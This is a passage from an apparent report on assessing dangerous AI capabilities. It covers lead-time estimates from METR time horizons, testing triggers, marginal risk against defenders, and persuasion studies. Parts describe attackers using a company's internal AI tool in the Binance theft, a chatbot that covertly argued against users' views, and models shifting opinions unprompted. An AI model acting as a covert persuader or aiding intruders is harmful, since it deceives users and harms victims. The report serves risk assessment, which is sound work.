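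General ability has also grown unevenly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. But in a related analysis, it found that the acceleration on three measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

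METR's November 2026 tests are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A general index made up mostly of checkable tasks could therefore give a timely warning about hacking but warn too early about a pathway that depends on judgement.

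### What a precursor task can show

Suppose a model can run the whole invoice fraud alone (task B) only when it keeps a false identity consistent over fifty emails (task A). Its success rate at B then cannot be higher than its rate at A. If it manages A 3% of the time, it will manage B at most 3% of the time.

Like any argument from inability, this one requires good elicitation, and it requires that nothing else can substitute for capability A. A model that loses track of its invented identity in a plain chat window might easily keep track of it when given a file for notes. It might also take over the real supplier's email account, in which case it would not need an invented identity.

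Passing A shows only that the model has overcome one obstacle. It may still be unable to redirect a payment, and learning to do so could take weeks or years. To use A as a warning, assessors need some evidence of how long models usually take to get from A to B.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest tracking several "precursory capabilities" on the path to each dangerous one. They divide this path into zones that end at a red line. They mainly criticize developers for sharing what they know late, often only when they release a model. They want developers to report precursory capabilities to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them, and the institutes to protect the information more strictly as a capability moves towards the red line. This would give outsiders, such as power grid owners, some of the warning time that only developers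 have now.

A series of precursor tasks is also more useful than a single one because each task stops being informative once models pass it. The tasks in RepliBench, AISI's tests of autonomous replication, could form such a series if assessors ordered them by difficulty.

### Calculating the lead time

METR's time horizon offers a way to estimate the distance between a precursor and the dangerous task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. If horizons double every d months, and a skilled person needs a hours for the precursor and b hours for the dangerous task, then:

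lead time = d × log₂(b/a)

Suppose the precursor task takes a skilled person 8 hours and the dangerous task takes 64. The dangerous task is eight times as long, so three doublings separate them.

METR estimated in 2025 that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but noted in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The lead time has therefore fallen from 21 months to about 11.

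The company cannot use all of this time. If it tests every three months, a model may gain the precursor capability just after one round of tests, and the company would not notice until the next. Preparing safeguards might take another six months.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 21.0 months | 10.8 months |
| After allowing three months between tests | 18.0 months | 7.8 months |
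| After allowing six months for safeguards | 12.0 months | 1.8 months |

To get 21 months of warning at the faster rate, the company would need a precursor that takes a skilled person only about 67 minutes. Models reached a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so the warning would have come around then, and nearly every model since would have triggered it again.

The eight-hour precursor is out of date too. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 64-hour task of the same kind is about 1.2 doublings away, or four and a half months, which is less than the six months the company needs to prepare safeguards.

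### Why the warning may come late

The calculation treats a model as dangerous once it succeeds half the time, but a much lower success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. By Ord's two formulas, an agent with an eight-hour horizon completes either 0.4% or 9% of 64-hour tasks. At 9%, an attacker who needs one success in about ten attempts would have a useful tool almost as soon as the model passed the precursor, leaving essentially no lead time. Zhao's reanalysis leaves it unclear which figure is more accurate.

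Another difficulty is that doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A model that could do a 4-minute precursor would therefore probably soon be able to do a 30-minute task, even though the two are almost three doublings apart. Outside this range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which gives some support to the example of 8 and 64 hours.

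Data on long tasks are limited, however. METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that last eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. If a model that appears to have an eight-hour horizon actually has an 18-hour one, models would reach a 64-hour horizon in about six and a half months instead of eleven.

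The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts that people failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

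Critics also question whether horizons on test tasks apply to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the dangerous task is as messy as the companies' internal research, AI could become able to do it a year and a half later than the calculation suggests.

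Whether that delay applies depends on the threat model. Breaking into a network resembles a test task, because the attacker can tell at each step whether something worked. Running a weapons programme is more like the companies' internal research, since a mistake may not show for months. Assessors can reduce the problem by choosing a precursor that is similar to the dangerous task in type as well as length.

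### When AI research speeds up

These lead times assume that the doubling time stays constant. A company that calculated a 21-month lead time in early 2025 would have had only about 14 months if the doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.6 after the first doubling. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each one after it took 20% less time than the one before, three doublings would take 8.8 months, and the company in the example would not be ready in time.

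AI research is an important enabling capability because progress in it shortens the warning time for every other threat. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026, a model reaches the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

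Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. She bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which she did not help to write. METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

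Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers for overall progress to double:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power and on how efficiently algorithms use it. If progress doubles while the growth of computing power stays the same, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
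3. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more help. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits the estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the second step. If Cotra is even roughly right, a threshold based on the overall pace of progress gives late warning, because AI must already be helping researchers a great deal before progress doubles. Measuring that help directly would give earlier warning.

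However, direct measurement has become harder. METR used to compare how long software developers took with and without AI. According to its *Progress Report*, some developers in a later study declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. Others ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on one task no longer measured their output. METR is now exploring other methods, such as automatically analyzing developers' sessions with coding agents.

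### What should trigger a new round of tests?

Companies at first tied their testing partly to effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests after a twofold increase. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for them after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements from further training and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

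A trigger based on raw compute can miss gains from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold, but a trigger set at a fourfold increase in raw compute would not go off. However, developers have to estimate effective compute, often from the same performance that the tests are supposed to measure.

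Training compute has become a poor trigger for capability testing, as recent figures from Anthropic show. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that required tests only above that level would not have covered those models. A forum user called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the models, and that the strongest may have used more.

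Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

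Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, but their loss was almost the same, so a trigger based on loss would have detected almost no change. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Developers could also change the loss figure by organising training or formatting the test differently, and a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

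Loss still has the advantage that developers know it earlier than capability scores. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could therefore schedule tests sooner when loss falls, but should not skip them because loss is stable. Anthropic plans to track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

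A developer can use its version of the Epoch index as the overall measure. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method places models and benchmarks on one scale, so a developer can estimate a model's score without running every benchmark. This makes frequent checks practical between full assessments.

### Safety margins

Each of the three companies also leaves a margin between its warning and the danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests, which are meant to be triggered if a model might reach the capability threshold before the next round of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have put the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, for Astra and Mythos 5.1 respectively.

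An alert threshold gives a company time to prepare only if the company has worked out how much time it needs. If safeguards take six months and tests take place every three, the alert should come at least nine months before a model can do the dangerous task, or two and a half doublings at METR's current rate. For a 64-hour task, that means a precursor task of about 11 hours or less. Treating an uncertain case as dangerous doesn't provide time by itself, because the company may have to add the safeguards immediately.

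Wide margins can also cause false alarms. Safeguards that respond to a false alarm can block legitimate biologists or security researchers, and staff who have seen several may take the next alarm less seriously. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers already specify the worrying capabilities in advance. If they also specify the size of the margin and the reason for it, outsiders can judge whether it is still wide enough when the pace of progress changes.

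### Sudden jumps and saturated tests

A precursor gives no warning if the first model to pass it also passes the dangerous task. In the example, this would happen if a company's next model had eight times the time horizon of its last. A fourfold jump would leave only one doubling, or 3.6 months, of warning. The move from GPT-4o to o1 shows that a new training method can produce a large gain without much change in the underlying model, so developers have good reason to test after a change of method, regardless of how much time has passed or how much compute they have added.

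Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR introduced longer tasks in January 2026, and its report for December to February already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added harder tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

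Once models pass a precursor task almost every time, assessors can no longer use it to rule out the dangerous capability or to measure how fast models are approaching it. They need to have a harder task ready before that happens. At the current pace of progress, a task that the best model completes only one time in ten may be too easy within a year.

A sudden jump in capability would be hardest to anticipate in biology. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable because assessors have no series of tasks of increasing length for originality or strategic judgement, two of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. METR's time horizon is based on software tasks, so it cannot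 be used to predict when a model will reach CB-2. A company could instead shorten its response time by preparing the CB-2 safeguards while its models are still below the threshold.

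## What does an assessment assume about defenders?

Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm depends partly on the defenders trying to prevent it. Banks freeze payments, suppliers screen orders for dangerous materials, software companies patch flaws, police make arrests and AI companies ban users. A threat model that mentions none of these defenders still contains assumptions about them, because each of its success rates reflects some level of defence.

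In the invoice fraud, the fraudsters have only a 0.7 chance of redirecting a payment because some firms phone the supplier before changing its bank details. They have only a 0.5 chance of moving the money because banks freeze some transfers. The assessment also assumes that the police don't arrest the pair before they make their 40 attempts for the year, and that the model's developer doesn't close their account.

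If nobody checked or froze anything, the last two steps would almost always succeed. With a model that raises the chance of winning trust to 0.3, about 22% of attempts would then work (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3), compared with 7.6% against ordinary defences. Tests without defenders, like those on AISI's earlier simulated networks, are closer to the 22% case. They measure what the model can do, so the assessor still has to estimate how much of that would get past defenders and their systems.

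### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to make assumptions about defenders explicit. To clarify arguments about open-weight models, Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk these models add beyond the risk from closed models, search engines or other existing tools. They call this the marginal risk.

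The six steps also work for other models. Suppose the invoice fraud victim's bank checks changed payment details with the supplier, and this stops 80% of redirected payments.

1. Identify the threat, including the actors and their resources. Two people with no technical training, three months and £2,000 pose as a supplier by email and get an invoice paid into their own account.
2. Establish the existing risk. Without the model, 2.52% of attempts succeed against firms whose banks make no such check.
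3. Describe the existing defences. The bank's check lets a fifth of the payments through, which cuts the success rate to about 0.5% (0.0252 × 0.2).
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those defences. The model triples the chance of winning trust, so the success rate rises to about 1.5%. With 40 attempts a year and £50,000 per success, the expected loss rises from £10,080 to £30,240, a marginal risk of £20,160 a year.
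5. Work out how easily defenders could respond. If the bank held these payments for two days and stopped 95% of them, the success rate would fall to about 0.4%, lower than before the model existed. Suppliers who really had changed banks would wait longer for their money.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The 80% figure comes from past frauds, for example, and the fraudsters might switch to firms whose banks don't check.

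The model triples the fraudsters' success rate whether or not the bank checks. But without the check, the model would add £100,800 a year to the expected loss, five times as much as with the check. An assessor who reported only the uplift ratio would give the same figure in both cases.

Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these six were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but stressed that this did not make them wrong.

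They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can run the same searches and patch what they find. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and the people depicted have no comparable defense.

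The first of these judgements assumed that defenders would invest in the new tools and keep better access to them than attackers. It dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated such searches with open models. By October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) stated that AI could easily find and exploit bugs and that standard defences were no longer sufficient.

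### When small increases add up

An obvious objection to marginal risk is that testers can use it to excuse any number of small increases in risk, for example by comparing each model only with the one before.

Defences with limited capacity make the problem worse. Suppose a bank's staff can check 1,000 suspicious payments a day and receive 900. Each new model adds 40. The first two models cause no extra losses, because the staff can still check all 980 payments. The third takes the number to 1,020, so 20 go unchecked. The first two developers could correctly report no marginal harm, although their models used up most of the bank's spare capacity. Kapoor and colleagues recognise that defences can fail in this way, and give the example of AI-generated child abuse material overwhelming the police.

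However, Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines in their fourth step, including hypothetical ones. An assessor could compare the third model with a world that has none of the three models. That comparison would attribute the 20 unchecked payments to all three together.

This answers the objection to the method, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the more flattering baseline. So someone other than the developers, such as a regulator, has to track the total and how much spare capacity defenders have.

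### When attackers and defenders both invest more

Better AI gives both sides better tools, so the assessor also needs to know which side gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the answer can change as both sides invest more. In one of their models, attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws. Attackers can use any flaw that they find and the defenders miss:

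S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here N is the number of flaws, A and D are the attackers' and defenders' effort, and S is the number of flaws that attackers can expect to be able to use. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attackers find | Share the defenders miss | Flaws the attackers can use |
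|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both sides helps the attackers. With enough searching, the defenders find nearly every flaw, and further searching by both sides helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps in the line and one with enough troops can cover all of it.

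The flaw-finding model assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody introduces new flaws. If both sides used the same AI system, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would favour the defenders. New flaws would favour the attackers unless defenders could find them faster than programmers created them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

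*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If attackers raise their effort from 10 to 50 while a company stays at 10, the number of flaws the attackers can use rises from 9 to 45.

Some kinds of harm may not follow this pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report makes only cautious claims about how the balance will shift in other areas.

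*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side the balance favours may not be very useful, since the aim is to help defenders in either case. But an assessor still needs an estimate for the particular target in the threat model, because the balance may be very different for a bank with a large security team than for a family business with one bookkeeper.

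### Finding flaws and fixing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once the defenders find it, but in 2026 finding flaws proved much quicker than fixing them. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software and collected 23,019 possible flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by 22 May and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 flaws.

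That is about 6% of the flaws reported. This figure is early, and maintainers have probably fixed many more since. But *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic described checking, disclosure and patching as the new bottleneck. An assessor using the formula should therefore set D to the number of flaws defenders fix. If each side finds 90 of 100 flaws but defenders fix only 6% of theirs, attackers can use about 85 flaws, compared with 9 if defenders fixed all the flaws they found.

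Developers can help by giving defenders a new model before other people get it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. Suppose each side would find 60 of 100 flaws with the model. If both get it on the same day, attackers can use all 60 they find until the fixes arrive, and then only the 24 that defenders missed. If defenders get it early enough to finish their fixes, attackers never have more than those 24. The length of the head start should therefore depend on how long fixes take. Developers can also help by keeping flaws secret while they are being fixed. Anthropic (2026) tells maintainers about confirmed flaws privately and gives them time to fix the software before it publishes the details.

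A developer's safeguards can also hinder defenders, because attackers and defenders search for flaws in much the same way. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that blocking suspicious traffic in real time would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. In the formula, a filter that cut both sides' discoveries from 60 to 40 would still leave attackers with 24 usable flaws (40 × 0.6), the same number as without it. If vetted defenders could bypass the filter and still find 60, attackers would have only 16 (40 × 0.4). This supports restricted access, provided that the vetting keeps attackers out.

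### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Defenders can also get ahead of attackers through formal verification, which means proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. This used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had produced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

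The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any crash it. For 239 of these tests, Claude wrote a proof that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash or a memory error, and a proof checker called Rocq verified it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

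In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof takes the defenders straight to the bottom row of the table for one kind of flaw in one piece of code, because attackers will not find that kind of flaw there however hard they search. But the proofs cover only the code that the tests run, on a simplified model of a particular type of computer, and the libraries may have other bugs. An assessor could reasonably lower the estimated chance of an attack through the proven code, but would have to recalculate the attack tree because attackers could choose another route.

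### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, by a route that involved one of the company's own AI tools. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) sets out the sequence from Binance's report:

- In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance later noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the breach had exposed the roles of people on the team.
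- In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a company that did not exist.
- On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines.
- Nine days later, they used one of those machines to start the theft. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and went on taking other currencies for nearly four hours.

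The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the only new element was the victim's AI and that none of the other steps required a model. Segal's company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but Binance itself reported the use of its internal tool. Its account leaves unclear how much the tool helped, and the attackers might have reached the two machines without it.

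An assessor who asked only what attackers could do with their own AI would miss attacks that use the defender's AI. A company's AI tools often have access to code, messages and other computers, and an intruder who controls an employee's machine may be able to use that access. A company could test this by giving testers control of one ordinary employee's computer and comparing how far they get with its AI tools switched on and then off. The difference would be the uplift that the defender's tools give an attacker.

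The theft also shows why a threat model should separate detection from response instead of assuming that an attack ends at the first alarm. Binance detected the June breach, but the attack continued. In October, an internal alert led staff to investigate, but suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and staff had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' permissions.

An assessment can also be wrong to assume that employees will report suspicious contacts. Segal points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal had no evidence that this happened at Binance. Companies can reduce the risk by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports having fallen for a fake interview.

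### Which defences should an assessor assume?

Assessors can assume no defences, today's defences, or those they expect once defenders have adapted. For the invoice fraud with the model's help, the choice changes the expected loss by a factor of 57:

| Assumed defences | Success rate | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | £432,000 |
| Today's, including the bank's check | 1.5% | £30,240 |
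| After adaptation, with the two-day hold | 0.4% | £7,560 |

Assuming no defences suits an early decision about whether a model needs further testing, because a model that cannot complete a pathway against an undefended target is unlikely to complete it against a defended one. It also suits decisions about how strong safeguards need to be, since a company should not count a safeguard when deciding whether it needs one. But the result can greatly exaggerate the expected harm. It can also hide a difference between two models that are equally good at breaking in when only one of them can avoid detection. And an undefended test network has no internal AI tool to hijack, so testing on it would not reveal a route like the one at Binance.

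It is natural to assume today's defences when a company is about to release a model on its own servers, because the company can later tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The main danger is that the figures describe an average target on the day of the assessment. If half of all firms use banks that don't check changed details, fraudsters who can identify those firms will succeed 7.6% of the time, five times the rate in the table. The assessment also needs an expiry date, because attackers will study and adapt to the defences.

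Assuming that defenders will adapt makes sense for decisions with long-lasting effects, such as which public defences to fund or whether to publish a model's weights, which the developer cannot recall. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that developers' safeguards can help with the most advanced capabilities, but that society will need wider defences as those capabilities spread.

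An assessor who relies on adaptation risks counting defences that nobody has built. If the bank takes 18 months to introduce the two-day hold, the same two fraudsters can expect to take an extra £34,020 in the meantime. The assessor should therefore say who has to act, how long it will take and who will pay, and report the expected losses during the transition separately.

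## How can harms without a decisive step be assessed?

A bank can stop an invoice fraud by holding the payment. Diffuse harms build up over many small interactions, so neither a defender nor a tester can single out one decisive step.

Household budgeting is an everyday example. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to a short conversation with an AI assistant about inflation and their finances. The AI generally recommended spending less, and this changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. The advice may be sound for each household, and a grader who read any one conversation would find nothing wrong with it. But if 20 million households each cut £30 a month because of such advice during a recession, shops would lose £600 million in sales a month, and some would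 lay off staff.

The step-by-step method works poorly for this case. No single step is necessary, so there is no bottleneck to test. Many companies' models contribute, and each developer could truthfully report that its own model made little difference. The effects also feed back into the causes, because shop workers who lose their jobs may ask an assistant about their budgets and get the same advice.

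### Three accounts of gradual harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves some out. They called the missing perspective structural, and one of their examples was that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Suppose AI made hidden submarines easier to find. A country that feared losing its submarines in a first strike might keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice. An accidental war would then be more likely, even though nobody had misused an AI system and no AI system had malfunctioned.

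Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an accumulative path to catastrophe. On this path, smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, political institutions and public trust, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In one feedback loop, governments watch citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor, but does not try to locate the critical thresholds.

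Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and governments that rely on taxes from workers have a reason to keep them content. If AI replaced most human labour, that reason would weaken even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Some remedies could make matters worse. State support for people who had lost their jobs, for example, would make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

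Researchers can still draw a harm without a decisive step as a pathway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart from AI capability through widespread use and lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic needs. But "AI displaces human labour" is not a task that a model can pass or fail, and according to the paper, much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and supports people.

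### AI against champion debaters

Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other part of this problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

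| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

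The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

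In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. Outside a study, people can leave the conversation, and they may listen more to a friend or a doctor.

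### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

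The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

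Secrecy may explain little of the gap. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but forbidding the AI to use evidence did. The gap more likely arose because the covert chatbot had few chances to argue, since people rarely ask for help with economic policy. If so, the result might not apply to subjects that users bring up every day, such as their health or relationships.

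Participants in the trial also received arguments against their existing views, so supporters and opponents moved in opposite directions. A company or government that wanted to influence a vote would push everyone the same way. In an electorate of 30 million where half use the same assistant, a shift of one percentage point among users would be 150,000 people, enough to decide a close election. The small size of such a shift may also be why this influence is hard to spot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies has carried over to the real world. That is good evidence against very large effects, but an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and would miss a one-point shift.

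### From one conversation to a population

A persuasion test measures what happens once someone is paying attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Simon argues that winning attention is the hard part. A saving of 25% to 52% is useful to a campaign, but much less dramatic than one would expect from the contest with the debaters.

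The number of people a threat reaches can reverse the ranking of two threats. Suppose 2% of voters would sit through an openly persuasive conversation that moves them by 21 points, while half of all voters use an assistant whose covert arguments move them by 1 point. The open conversations shift the electorate by 0.42 points (0.02 × 21) and the covert arguments by 0.5 (0.5 × 1). A test that measures only the effect of a single conversation would rank the open conversation as far more dangerous.

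Reach may also change quickly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI text conversations, sometimes to persuade voters. AI models may also influence people when nobody intends it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that models shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade. A test that always instructs the model to persuade would not show how much it influences people by default.

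One-conversation tests are still useful for comparing models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A developer could notice from such a comparison that a new model is much more persuasive than the last, even if the developer could not estimate how many votes that would change.

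### Why company policies disagree about persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped it and set five criteria for a tracked risk:

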